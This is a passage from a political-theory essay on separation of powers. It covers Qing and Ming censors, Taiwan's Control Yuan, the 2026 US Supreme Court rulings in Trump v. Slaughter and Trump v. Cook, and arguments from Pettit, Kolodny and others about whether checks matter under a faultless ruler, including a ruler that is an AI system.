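*Decisions*, a chapter on the Qing dynasty censor Guo Xiu, says that censors "launched impeachments, but they did not control their impact". A censor began an impeachment by writing a memorial, a formal document addressed to the emperor. From about the 1430s, the grand secretaries, the emperor's senior advisers, usually drafted a reply and pasted it to the front of the memorial. Palace eunuchs carried the papers to and from the emperor, who was supposed to approve the draft or change it. The emperor could order an investigation, punish the accused, punish the accuser, or do nothing.

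An emperor could often defeat a memorial by ignoring it. The Wanli emperor, who reigned from 1572 to 1620, stopped seeing most of his officials and left papers unanswered in the palace. The eunuchs could also alter instructions on their way out of the palace. In the 1620s the Tianqi emperor preferred carpentry to governing, and the eunuch Wei Zhongxian ran much of the state for him.

The supervising secretaries, a related group of Ming officials, had the nearest thing to a veto. They examined imperial documents before these went to the ministries, and could return any they thought improper to the palace. The emperor then had to reconsider, but if he insisted, the order went out. The secretaries might therefore change the mind of an emperor who was careless or badly informed, but they could only delay a determined one.

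### When criticism worked

The most famous success came nearly eight centuries before the Ming system took shape. In 626 the ministers of Emperor Taizong of the Tang dynasty proposed to draft well-built youths below the normal age for military service. The order needed several officials' signatures, and the remonstrance official Wei Zheng repeatedly refused to sign. Taizong summoned him angrily. Wei answered that draining a pond catches every fish but leaves none for the next year. He added that the emperor had promised to govern by good faith and was already breaking his word. Taizong withdrew the order and rewarded him.

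Wee's *Chinese emperors needed critics, just as world leaders do today* calls Taizong one of the few emperors to heed his remonstrance official. Wei had a small procedural power because the order needed his signature. But the young men stayed at home because Taizong listened; he could have dismissed Wei and found someone else to sign.

Two cases from 1425 show this more clearly, because they happened within a few months under the same Ming ruler, the Hongxi emperor. Yi Qian, a judicial official who had once been a censor, criticised government policy so bluntly that the emperor barred him from court audiences. Over the following weeks the emperor noticed that officials had almost stopped submitting criticism, and his adviser Yang Shiqi told him why. The emperor then issued an edict admitting his mistake, let Yi return to court and later promoted him to a senior post in the Censorate.

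Soon afterwards Li Shimian, a scholar in the Hanlin Academy, which supplied the court with drafters and advisers, criticised the emperor's private conduct during the mourning period for his father. Guards beat Li, breaking three of his ribs. The emperor then made him an investigating censor and ordered him to review one prisoner and raise one matter every day. After Li's third memorial, the emperor imprisoned him. The emperor died that month. His successor at first meant to have Li executed, but pardoned him after questioning him in person.

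The institutions were identical in both cases, and neither man had any legal protection. Yi benefited from the emperor's real incentive to tolerate critics, since an emperor who punishes them soon hears nothing useful. But this incentive restrains only a ruler who notices and minds when criticism stops, and the Hongxi emperor apparently preferred not to hear criticism of his private life.

### When the accuser died

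In 1624 Yang Lian, a vice censor-in-chief, submitted a memorial charging Wei Zhongxian with twenty-four crimes, including usurping the emperor's authority. Many other officials supported Yang. But the emperor trusted Wei, who also had influence over the flow of papers, so Yang received a rebuke in reply. He was out of office before the end of the year. In 1625 Wei's agents arrested him on a false charge of bribery, and he died under torture in the prison of the imperial bodyguard, which could seize and punish officials without going through an ordinary court. Several of his allies, including the censor Zuo Guangdou, died the same way. Wei fell in 1627 because the Tianqi emperor died and the next emperor disliked him.

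Yang had evidence, courage and a strong motive, and his office entitled him to make the accusation. But he had no authority to act on it, and he was not independent of the emperor, who did. He could speak only to the emperor, and the man he accused was the intermediary between them.

A censor was safer if the emperor already wanted the accusation. In early 1688 Guo Xiu impeached Mingju, who had been at the Kangxi emperor's side for nearly a decade and was the most powerful official at court. Guo was a convinced Confucian, but he had also picked up a signal that the impeachment would be welcome. The emperor ordered no investigation and allowed no discussion. He replied with a long edict that used the affair as a lesson for officials, and Mingju lost his post.

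Ming emperors had gone further. According to *明代言官承旨弹劾现象分析* (2023), an article on censors who impeached at the emperor's direction, emperors from the Zhengtong reign (1436–1449) onwards who wanted to punish an official asked censors to impeach him, so that the punishment would appear to follow proper procedure. The emperor chose the target, started the accusation and decided the result, but anyone who read only the documents would see an independent accuser and a separate judge.

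Hucker calls the Censorate a "durable solution" to the problem of control in government, which is a fair description of its work on officials. A separate office with its own staff gave the emperor information that the ministries would have hidden, and he had both the authority and a reason to act on it. The baker whom a magistrate had robbed could benefit from this. If the emperor himself wanted the baker dead, a censor could only plead with him. Remonstrance made the emperor more likely to think before acting, much as Hobbes's more orderly ruler does, but it was not a check, because he could act without the censor's agreement.

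The two tasks have fared differently in modern times. In 1951 Hucker thought that the bodies the new Communist government had set up to supervise its officials partly resembled the old inspection system, though he doubted that the tradition had inspired them and noted how much they borrowed from the Soviet Union. The Diplomat argues that remonstrance has disappeared under Xi Jinping. Inspection is useful to any ruler who depends on subordinates, so it is more likely to survive a change of regime than a duty to contradict the ruler.

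### Sun Yat-sen and the Control Yuan

Sun Yat-sen, a revolutionary who became the Chinese republic's first provisional president in 1912, wanted to keep the Censorate's work without the emperor. In a 1906 speech in Tokyo, he proposed a constitution that added two branches to the legislature, executive and judiciary. One would select civil servants by examination, and the other, the control branch, would investigate and impeach officials. Western constitutions gave the power to impeach to the legislature, and Sun thought legislatures used it to bully the executive. He hoped that a separate branch that did not make laws and could not take over a ministry would have less reason to abuse this power.

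Sun proposed separating functions more finely than Montesquieu did. His proposal also addresses a weakness in the American system, where members of Congress who share the president's party have little motive to accuse him. But the members of a separate institution have a motive of their own only if someone other than the accused chooses them.

The Nationalist government opened its Control Yuan (*yuan* means a branch of government) in 1931, while it ruled China as a one-party state. In 1934 the Control Yuan impeached the minister of railways, Gu Mengyu, over a purchasing contract. Party leaders protected him and then restricted the publication of impeachments. A separate branch held the power to impeach, but the party controlled all five branches, much as the PRI did in Mexico.

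Under the constitution of 1947, which the Nationalists took to Taiwan two years later, provincial and city councils elected the members of the Control Yuan. The Control Yuan could accuse an official, but a separate disciplinary body decided the case, so the Control Yuan did not combine prosecuting and judging as the old Censorate had. One of its most prominent targets was Li Zongren, the vice-president, who had moved to New York and lost all influence before the National Assembly removed him in 1954. Another was the serving premier, Yu Hung-chun, whom it impeached in 1957 although President Chiang Kai-shek supported him. The disciplinary body reprimanded Yu, and he remained premier until the following summer. A censor could not have achieved this much against an emperor's favourite without losing his post, but the impeachment left the government's conduct much as before.

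During Taiwan's transition to democracy, a 1992 constitutional amendment gave the president the power to nominate all 29 members of the Control Yuan, so the people who investigate the president's officials would owe their nomination to the president. Nominees needed the consent of an elected assembly, a role that passed to the legislature in 2000. This requirement guarded against the appointment of loyalists, but it also let the legislature keep the seats empty. When the members' terms ended in early 2005, the opposition majority refused to consider President Chen Shui-bian's nominees. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2007 that the legislature could not do this, but the court had no way to make legislators vote. Taiwan had no working Control Yuan for three and a half years, until a new president from the majority's own party filled the seats in 2008.

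In January 2025, when the president's party again lacked a legislative majority, the legislature cut most of the Control Yuan's operating budget. Politicians from both main parties have proposed abolishing it and giving its powers to other branches. Sun gave the power of investigation to a separate branch so that the legislature could not use it to threaten the executive, but that branch still depends on others to appoint its members and fund its work.

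## Separation inside the executive branch and the unitary executive

In the United States, the main dispute over officials who might restrain a president from inside the government is who may dismiss them, rather than who appoints or funds them. Suppose an independent commission enforces the bread law, and one of its members refuses the president's order to charge John Miller. Her refusal does little to protect Miller if the president can replace her the next morning.

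### The argument for a single executive

The unitary executive theory holds that all executive power belongs to the president, who must be able to control everyone who uses it. Chief Justice John Roberts adopted its main argument in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The argument has five steps:

1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president.
2. Nobody can carry out all the laws alone, so officers use that power on the president's behalf.
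3. The president must answer to the voters for what these officers do, and so must control them.
4. A president controls officers only if he can dismiss them at will, meaning for any reason or none.
5. So Congress may not restrict the dismissal of officers who use executive power.

Step 3 relies on Alexander Hamilton's warning that when several people share the executive, they accuse one another and the public cannot tell whom to blame. The Anti-Federalists had made the same complaint about powers shared between branches. For step 4, Roberts relied on the First Congress, which debated in 1789 who could remove the heads of the new departments and passed laws that assumed the president already had this power.

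Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. She argued that Roberts was assuming what he had to prove, that "executive power" includes a right of dismissal that Congress cannot limit. The English Crown had no such right, she said, since Parliament often restricted its power to remove even senior officers. She also cited Hamilton, who wrote that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint". Roberts answered that by "displace" Hamilton may have meant "replace", and that Hamilton later described removal as part of the executive power. Sotomayor thought the Congress of 1789 had decided only that presidents could dismiss officers, not that Congress could never set limits. Roberts thought the first point settled the second, because Congress cannot cut back a power that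 the Constitution grants.

Step 4 is also doubtful as a claim about how government works. A president names the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), influences its budget and, even before the ruling, could dismiss members for neglect or misconduct. Sotomayor pointed out that the commission's priorities had changed with each recent president. Step 4 therefore holds only if the president must have complete control, which answering to voters does not obviously require.

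### Checks from within

The case for checks inside the executive branch starts from the weakness of outside checks. When the president's party controls Congress, members have little motive to resist him. In 2006 the law professor Neal Katyal argued that the executive should therefore contain its own separation of powers, with departments whose work overlaps, a protected civil service and a neutral official to settle disputes between agencies. Jon Michaels, another law professor, sees a rough copy of the three branches inside each agency. Political appointees play the role of the president, career civil servants play the role of the courts, and the legislature's role falls to members of the public who comment on proposed rules.

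| Internal check | What makes refusal possible | In the bread case |
|---|---|---|
| Civil servant | Protection from dismissal for political reasons | An inspector will not record a false weight |
| Inspector general | A duty to report to Congress as well as to the agency | An auditor finds that the ministry raids only its critics |
| Independent commission | Fixed terms, members from both parties, dismissal only for cause | Commissioners vote against charging Miller |
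| Separate adjudicator | No supervision by the staff who bring charges | A hearing officer rejects the ministry's evidence |

Nobody elects these officials, and they can block a policy that voters chose as easily as they can block an abuse. They may not be neutral either. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, noted that William Humphrey, an early FTC commissioner, seems to have owed his post to party loyalty and had close ties to a lumber industry that the commission had investigated. An independent commission also usually combines the functions of writing rules, bringing charges and deciding cases. It is valuable as a check because it has several people who can refuse the president, not because it separates these functions.

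### *Trump v. Slaughter*

President Franklin Roosevelt fired Humphrey without giving a reason, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that limit in its 1935 ruling on "quasi" powers, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Congress later created dozens of commissions with similar protection.

In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3. It held that the limit on dismissing FTC commissioners violates the separation of powers, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

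The ruling depended on classifying all the commission's main work as executive. Congress has banned "unfair or deceptive" practices, and the commission makes binding rules about what those words cover. Roberts held that filling in a statute this way is part of executing it. He said the same of the commission's decisions in cases it hears itself, and he placed its lawsuits at the core of executive power. This comes close to the body test, under which whatever an executive agency does counts as executive. By this reasoning, a bread commission that writes the weighing rule, charges Miller and tries him has used only executive power, so the president may dismiss its members for acquitting Miller.

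Sotomayor replied that the FTC could already investigate, make rules and bring charges in 1935. If it had since gained improper powers, she argued, the Court could have struck those down and kept the commissioners' protection from removal. She also argued that the rule on party balance now means little, since a president can fire every member from the other party. The FTC was left with two commissioners, both Republicans.

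Roberts's best reply was that Slaughter's position had no clear limit. If Congress may protect any officer from removal whenever that seems reasonable, it could take most of the Justice Department out of the president's control. Sotomayor answered that Congress had not done anything like this in the ninety years since *Humphrey's Executor*, and that courts could intervene if it ever stopped a president from carrying out his constitutional duties.

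Critics outside the Court were harsher. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) accuses Roberts of selecting historical evidence to fit the result. In *A President Unbound*, Chemerinsky (2026) calls the decision a major reduction in checks and balances and thinks it effectively overruled a 1988 decision that protected an independent prosecutor investigating senior officials.

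### What *Trump v. Cook* decided

On the same day, the Court ruled on Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A housing official had accused her of mortgage fraud over loans she took out before joining its board. Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" and sent her a dismissal letter five days after the accusation became public. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause".

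Two summaries of the decision differ, though each is right about part of the opinion. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the Court held the governors' protection constitutional.

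In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices refused to suspend a lower court's order that kept Cook in office during her lawsuit. They did so because the statute entitled her to notice of the charges and a chance to respond before dismissal, and Trump's post had not provided these. The government was therefore unlikely to win its appeal. The majority also rejected the government's broader arguments:

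- Courts may review whether a president had cause.
- "Cause" sets a substantial threshold, though the Court did not define it fully.
- A court may keep a governor in office while her case continues.

The opinion also declared the governors' protection constitutional. The government had not disputed this, but Justice Clarence Thomas did in his dissent. The Court did not decide whether the accusation was true or would justify dismissal, and Trump may try again to dismiss Cook after giving her a chance to answer it.

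The Supreme Court relied on history to justify treating the Federal Reserve differently. The founding generation had created a national bank in 1791 that presidents did not control, because even the suspicion of political interference could ruin its credit. This suggests the founders did not think every public body had to answer to the president. But the Federal Reserve can also seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks like executive power. If the five-step argument is sound, it is hard to see why a long tradition should exempt such an agency. And if tradition can create exceptions, commissions whose members are protected from removal, which date back to 1887, also have some claim to one.

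### Who is still protected

| Official | Can Congress restrict dismissal? |
|---|---|
| FTC commissioner | No |
| Federal Reserve governor | Yes |
| Judge of the Tax Court, which is outside the judicial branch | Left open |
| Lower-ranking officer whom a department head appoints | Not decided; older cases allow some protection |
| Career civil servant | Not decided; older cases support protection |

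The last two rows concern far more people than the rest. The government conceded in argument that its logic extended to lower-ranking officers, and perhaps to career staff. Gillian Metzger, a law professor, told the ABA Journal it was notable that the majority wrote so broadly about "subordinates" without making an exception for the civil service. Chemerinsky thinks the Court may distinguish officers from ordinary employees. A 2026 regulation placed tens of thousands more jobs in a category without the usual protection against dismissal.

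### Between branches and within one

*Slaughter* strengthens the separation between Congress and the president. Roberts argued that when the president doesn't control a commission, Congress gains influence over it, so the commission is still subject to politics. In his view, Congress makes the law but may not also decide how much control the president has over the people who carry it out.

Inside the executive, the ruling has the opposite effect. The president used to need the agreement of commissioners he could not freely replace. The commissioners are still separate people, but they now all depend on him for their jobs, as legislators and judges did in Mexico under the PRI. The commission still makes rules, brings charges and decides cases, so the ruling has not separated its functions.

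Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about the power it gave presidents. Congress had let commissions make rules and decide cases, perhaps only because it thought presidents could not use those powers. Now, he wrote, "the pen ultimately rests in the President's hand". A company that has angered the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, only to face a new rule from a second and a hearing before a third. Congress gave these powers away by a simple majority, but a president would probably veto a bill to take them back, and overriding the veto would require two-thirds of each house. Gorsuch wanted the courts to return rule-making to Congress and trials to independent judges, which would reduce the president's power without protecting any commissioner.

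Congress could also restore some internal checks without limiting the president's power to fire commissioners. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present before a commission can act, or a vote large enough to need support from the minority party. Under either rule, a president who fired all his opponents might leave the commission unable to act. This would deter him if he wanted to use the commission against someone, but not if he wanted it to stop enforcing the law.

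### AI and the practical limits on control

The power to dismiss a disobedient official is useful only to a president who knows about the disobedience. The executive branch has nearly three million employees. President Harry Truman predicted that his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen. Eight months before *Slaughter*, Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, argued that the practical difficulty of controlling so many people had always restrained presidents more than the law had. He estimated that even a diligent president can follow only twenty or thirty issues. Officials decide the rest, and they may delay orders, misread them or never learn what the president wants.

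Rozenshtein thinks AI can remove this limit in two ways. First, the president can use it to monitor officials. In 2025 the administration asked federal employees to list their weekly accomplishments and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Similar tools could search their messages for signs of dissent. Second, a model of the president's preferences can apply his views directly. He would then not need to find and dismiss a reluctant inspector, because the model would already have decided the case.

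Rozenshtein presents an AI system that copies the president's preferences into millions of decisions as the logical end of the unitary executive theory. If the president should control all execution of the laws because the whole nation elects him, then such a system looks like perfect accountability. Rozenshtein finds that conclusion absurd and takes it as a reason to doubt the theory. He suggests that the friction presidents complain about may be part of what prevents tyranny.

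One objection is that the model may get the president's preferences wrong. A president who has never thought about wetland permits may have no preference about them, and his speeches may conflict. Rozenshtein's answer is to show the president a sample of decisions from time to time and correct the model. Suppose the model makes a million decisions a year, the president would disagree with 2 per cent of them, and he reviews twenty a day. He will see 7,300 decisions a year, including about 146 errors. That is enough to estimate the error rate well, but some 19,850 other wrong decisions will stand unless someone challenges them. He may also simply accept the model's answers on subjects that are new to him, in which case the model is shaping the preferences it is meant to follow.

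This weakens the claim that such a system would be accountable, since voters would be judging the president for choices that neither he nor any official had made. It does much less to answer the worry about lost checks, because a model that misreads the president still replaces the inspector who might have objected, and the people who train and adjust it gain power that voters did not give them.

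A stronger objection is that the president's wishes are not the law. An agency must still follow required procedures and the statute that gives it power, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural laws such as the Administrative Procedure Act. Under that act, agencies must usually invite public comment on a proposed rule, and courts can strike down arbitrary decisions. A model's prediction that the president would prefer a refusal is not a valid reason to refuse a permit that meets the legal test. *Cook* also shows that a court can stop a president who skips a required step.

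These protections are strong when an agency makes a rule or decides a case, but much weaker when it chooses whom to investigate. Courts generally do not review decisions not to enforce a law, because agencies have to ration their time. Suppose the model sends inspectors only to bakeries whose owners supported the opposition, and the inspectors find a few underweight loaves in each. Every charge is accurate and every baker gets a hearing. A baker could complain of selective prosecution, but he would have to prove why the ministry chose him. A human official drawing up the same list would have known the reason and could have refused.

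## Which of the ideals is said to be valuable in itself

An inspector's power to refuse an order is useful when a president is vindictive, but it would be harder to justify if presidents never were. Madison, however, seemed to value separation whatever rulers are like. In *The Particular Structure of the New Government and the Distribution of Power*, usually called *The Federalist 47*, he wrote that no political truth "is certainly of greater intrinsic value".

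But the reasons he gave all concern what separation prevents. His critics had called it an "essential precaution in favor of liberty", and he accepted the description. A precaution is worth taking because of the danger it guards against. He also borrowed Montesquieu's warnings that the same ruler might make tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically, and that a judge with executive power "might behave with all the violence of an oppressor".

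Madison probably used "intrinsic" to mean the worth of the truth apart from the fame of the people who endorsed it. The same sentence describes the truth as "stamped with the authority" of enlightened friends of liberty, much as a coin has a stamp as well as the value of its metal. A truth about how to avoid tyranny can be very important even if separation is not good for its own sake.

His phrase "the very definition of tyranny" is harder to explain in this way. It implies, without giving a reason, that a ruler who held all the powers would be a tyrant even if he never harmed anyone.

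### Three kinds of value and the faultless ruler

A baker's hearing before a magistrate could have any of three kinds of value.

| Kind of value | Why the hearing would matter | What would make it pointless |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | It catches mistakes | A better way of catching them |
| Constitutive | Being heard is part of respectful treatment | Respectful treatment turning out not to matter |
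| Intrinsic | It is good for its own sake | Nothing outside the hearing itself |

A practice can have more than one kind of value. People often call something "valuable in itself" when they mean only that it is more than a means to an end, which leaves open whether its value is constitutive or intrinsic.

A thought experiment can separate instrumental value from the other two kinds. Suppose that one ruler holds all the power of the state and never makes a mistake or abuses it. If his subjects still lack something valuable, that thing is more than a means to good government. Its value is constitutive if its absence matters because of some larger good, such as respect or freedom, and intrinsic if its absence matters in itself.

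"Faultless" here has to refer to results. If it meant that the ruler never wronged anyone in any way, he would hold a hearing whenever he owed one, and the test would be circular. So he makes the laws a wise assembly would make and fines exactly the bakers an honest court would convict. Everyone also knows that he is faultless, since otherwise his subjects might fear him out of ignorance.

### Separate functions

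Suppose a ruler does not distinguish between making rules, inspecting and judging. He walks into a bakery and collects the same fine a court would have imposed. On Waldron's view, the baker still has a complaint.

Waldron is less clear about which kind of value he means. He writes that each phase of power "is important in itself", and that separation rests on "intrinsic grounds of differentiation of function". But he also writes that power is "exercised more respectfully so far as its subjects are concerned" when it comes in stages, and that the stages embody "concerns about liberty, dignity, and respect".

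The constitutive reading fits better. Waldron uses "intrinsic grounds" to mean that the reasons for separating functions lie in the differences between them, not in a need to create bodies that can check one another. When he calls each phase important in itself, he adds that each raises its own institutional concerns. He never claims that the phases would be worth having if they did nothing for the people under them. If they were good for their own sake, officials would have some reason to go through them even before throwing away mouldy flour that belonged to nobody.

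Some stages pass the test more easily than others. A ruler who matched the results of an honest court would have to publish his rules in advance, because an honest court would not convict a baker of breaking a secret rule. The hearing is harder to defend, because this ruler already knows what the baker will say and whether it is true. Waldron could answer that a hearing treats the baker as someone with a view of his own, whom the state must hear before it acts. That is a reason to hold a hearing, but the baker may see it as a pretence if it cannot change the result.

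None of this counts against having a single ruler. If keeping functions separate is part of respectful government, one person can do it, as the more orderly of the two Hobbesian rulers does.

### Separate persons and checks as means

The usual arguments for separate persons do not apply to a faultless ruler. He can judge his own case because he has no bias, nobody needs to refuse his orders, and he makes no mistakes for voters to trace. Kavanagh recommends different people for making and reviewing decisions because someone who does both may be prone to "bias and self-interest", and this reason concerns results. The argument from efficiency also fails, since the faultless ruler is at least as good as anyone else at every task.

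Kavanagh's point that people care which body decides survives the test. An assembly's connection to the voters gives it authority to make policy on their behalf, and an unelected ruler lacks that authority however good his policies are. His subjects' loss is real, but it is a loss of democracy, since an elected assembly that also ran the ministries and the courts would still have its connection to the voters.

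Madison applied a similar test to checks. If angels governed, he wrote in *The Federalist 51*, "neither external nor internal controuls on government would be necessary". He described checks as making up for "the defect of better motives" and called justice "the end of government". As in *The Federalist 48*, he treated checks as a means to separation, and separation as a means to liberty.

His remark about angels is not quite right, because good motives do not prevent mistakes. An angel might forget that loaves lose weight as they cool, and a second angel with a veto might catch the error. Checks would be unnecessary only if the ruler were also never wrong. But catching mistakes is an instrumental benefit too.

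### Pettit on power that nobody misuses

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the strongest reason to think that the faultless ruler's subjects would still lack something. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) defines freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". Pettit calls this freedom non-domination and traces the idea to ancient Rome, where it distinguished a citizen from a slave. A kind master's slave might do as he pleased, but only because his master allowed it.

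The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, a person who walks through a door depends on the doorkeeper's willingness to leave it open. Berlin's official theory counts this person as free, because nobody has interfered, but Pettit's does not.

According to *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, penalizing it, or misleading the chooser about it. Someone dominates a person by having the power to interfere more or less at will in that person's "basic liberties", the choices that matter for a good life in their society, such as speaking, moving house or making contracts. Pettit holds that people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

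Under the faultless ruler, a baker runs his shop as he likes. The ruler could close it tomorrow, though he never will. Pettit distinguishes two reasons to worry about such power. One depends on how likely the ruler is to misuse it, and here the likelihood is zero. The other is that he has the power at all. Pettit thinks people can reasonably find this "objectionable in itself", however unlikely misuse is. Pettit also holds that a complaint about domination can call for new institutions without blaming anyone, so the ruler need not have done anything wrong.

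On this view, restraints on power have constitutive value. Pettit compares laws that protect people from one another to antibodies in the blood, which constitute immunity. Restraints on a ruler can be part of freedom in the same way. People who agree on this can still disagree about why freedom matters. According to *Preserving Republican Freedom*, the usual view is that non-domination is good for a person's well-being, while the philosopher Rainer Forst bases its value on moral duty.

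Some writers define domination differently from Pettit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some describe dominating power as discretionary, and others as "unlimited by the interests of those under its sway". A ruler who always served his subjects' interests might not dominate them under the second definition. Pettit answers that power dominates if it is unchecked, however well it is used.

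This answer will not persuade someone who sees nothing wrong with unchecked power in perfect hands. Pettit has to rely on examples, and slavery is a less decisive one than it seems. Real masters beat and sold people, so slavery would be terrible even if unused power were harmless. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that several things would each be enough to make them wrong. The doorkeeper is a better example because he does no harm, but some people will think that a person who can always walk through every door has all the freedom worth wanting.

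### Kolodny on standing beneath another person

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, explains differently what is wrong with a kind master. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025) describes worries about domination as "an unstable amalgam" of two concerns, that people want to be safe from invasion and that they do not want to rank below anyone in a social hierarchy. A kind master who invades nobody's rights still ranks above everyone else.

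As Pettit presents Kolodny's theory, unequal power puts one person beneath another only when it affects how they relate. It can do so when the stronger person uses or welcomes the power, or when the weaker person submits to it. Submission includes feeling grateful for kind treatment, and a faultless ruler is very likely to inspire such gratitude. A baker who thanks the ruler for leaving his shop open, for example, already treats the ruler as a superior.

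Kolodny also believes that some conditions can stop an official's power from making citizens inferior:

- Impersonal reasons justify the official's power, and the official uses it only for such reasons.
- The official's decisions apply to the official as well as to everyone else.
- Citizens have equal opportunity to influence how the official uses the power.
- The official must answer to citizens for its use, and citizens do not have to answer to the official in the same way.

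A faultless ruler could meet the first two conditions, but his subjects cannot influence him or call him to account. Kolodny's theory may still give weaker grounds for condemning him than Pettit's does, because Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is always necessary. Pettit also complains that it is unclear whether something must force officials to meet the conditions or they can do so just by choosing to behave well. If choosing is enough, a modest ruler who regretted his power might meet most of the conditions.

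Kolodny's theory also suggests a reason for separate persons unrelated to bias. He thinks a hierarchy is less objectionable when it applies only in limited contexts. An inspector who is also legislator and magistrate has power over the baker in most of the baker's dealings with the state, rather than only when weighing bread. Dividing the offices therefore makes it less likely that any one person will be the baker's superior in everything.

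But dividing the offices does not rule out hierarchy. Kolodny points out that a person in a caste system has no single superior, but ranks below every member of the higher caste. If the same few families filled all the offices, as the wheat-growing families did in the earlier example, the baker would still rank below them. Kolodny's concern also applies only to natural individuals, because he thinks only they can rank above or below one another. An AI system could not be anyone's superior in this sense, though the people who controlled it could.

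### Arendt on sovereignty

Pettit and Kolodny both start from the position of the person under power, while the political theorist Hannah Arendt asked whether a republic should contain a supreme power at all. In *On Revolution* (1963), she described "the consistent abolition of sovereignty within the body politic of the republic" as perhaps America's greatest political innovation. Waldron quotes her in support of one possible reason for dividing power, which is that Americans wanted no body in their constitution to have the sovereignty of the British Parliament. He calls this reason "purely symbolic" but no less important for that.

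The subjects of a faultless ruler would have good laws, but they would again live under a sovereign, someone with supreme authority. The absence of a sovereign has constitutive value if it is part of what makes a country a republic of equal citizens.

This argument supports dividing power, whatever kinds of power the different bodies hold, so the two bread boards with vetoes over each other would satisfy it. A defender of the British system could reply that a sovereign parliament does not make citizens unequal if they all have a vote in choosing it. Arendt's supporters would then need to show that the loss is more than symbolic, perhaps by borrowing Pettit's argument about unchecked power.

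### Does non-domination require three branches?

Someone could accept that unchecked power makes people unfree and still deny that freedom requires a legislature, an executive and a judiciary, since any reliable form of accountability might be enough. Pettit's own proposals largely support this objection. He identifies three ways a state can dominate its citizens and proposes a remedy for each.

| Power of the state | Remedy that Pettit suggests |
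|---|---|
| Keeping people inside its borders | A constitutional right to leave |
| Treating like cases differently | Rule-of-law constraints, probably with divided authority |
| Imposing whatever general laws it likes | Elections, and freedom to contest decisions in the courts, the media and the streets |

Divided authority appears only in the second remedy. Pettit says that "mutually checking centers of power", including at least an independent judiciary, would probably be needed to make officials obey rule-of-law constraints. Citizens are free only if they share control of the state, so some kind of accountability is part of their freedom. Separate branches are valuable in this argument as a means to that accountability, and a different arrangement that bound officials just as firmly would serve as well.

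Pettit suggests a test of whether citizens have enough control. When a decision goes against someone, such as a plan to build a prison near his house, he should have good reason to think it was just tough luck and need not have come from ill will. The faultless ruler would pass this test, since he has no ill will. He fails Pettit's further requirement that citizens share in controlling the state on roughly equal terms.

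Kolodny, drawing on the political theorist Thomas Simpson, doubts that any arrangement could provide this freedom. If the people as a whole can check the state, they seem to have unchecked power over each individual. The baker would then depend on his flawed neighbours instead of a faultless ruler.

Pettit replies that the people are a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting in elections and protesting against abuses, but that they cannot form new plans together as a government can. Similarly, drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this gives them no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

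The reply works well for a large and scattered electorate. It is weaker where a disciplined party can make plans for its supporters and the officials it selects, as the PRI did in Mexico. Pettit also accepts that a group without formal organisation can dominate someone. His example is a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the others would back him if he ordered a customer to leave. A baker in a small town that hates him could be in the same position, and would then need a court that his neighbours did not control.

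### Is the test too unrealistic?

No ruler is faultless, so people who write constitutions have to plan for officials who make mistakes and abuse their power. The instrumental arguments may be all they need for most of their decisions. The test instead helps people find out what could replace an ideal without loss. If separate persons are only a means to unbiased judgment, people could give them up for a better means. But even perfectly accurate punishment cannot replace advance notice if giving notice is part of treating people with respect.

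A more serious difficulty is that people may be unable to believe in the faultless ruler even for the sake of argument, and may recoil from him simply because they imagine he will go wrong one day. Pettit has a more ordinary example, of someone who learns only afterwards that another person had power over him. Suppose the baker discovers that for ten years the minister of trade could have closed his shop at will, but never did and has since lost the power. Pettit would say the baker was not fully free in those years. If the baker agrees, he cannot be worrying about what the minister will do next, but he might still be objecting to the risk he ran, so the example does not completely isolate Pettit's point.

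The idea of a ruler who never errs is also clearer for some kinds of work than for others. A ruler can be right or wrong about whether a loaf weighs 740 grams, but bakers and customers can want different rules about how much a loaf should weigh without either being mistaken. If several rules would be equally reasonable, the ruler's faultlessness does not determine which he should choose, and it gives him no better claim to choose than the people who will have to live under the rule.

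## One AI system performing all three functions

Bakers have reason to want to read the rules they must live under, argue about them and see them applied as written. An AI system that did all the state's work on bread could make this easy or impossible, depending on its design, so it might satisfy the ideal of separation of functions. No design could satisfy the other two ideals, separation of persons and positive checks, because nobody else would hold an office.

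### Two designs

In the direct design, officials give the system a goal, such as reducing what customers lose on underweight bread, and let it decide how to achieve it. The system reads the scales in every bakery and calculates which deduction from each baker's account would best serve the goal. One morning it takes $60 from John Miller but only $15 from a baker across the street whose loaves weigh the same, because it predicts that the smaller loss will be enough to change the second baker's habits. There was no rule that either baker could have read beforehand.

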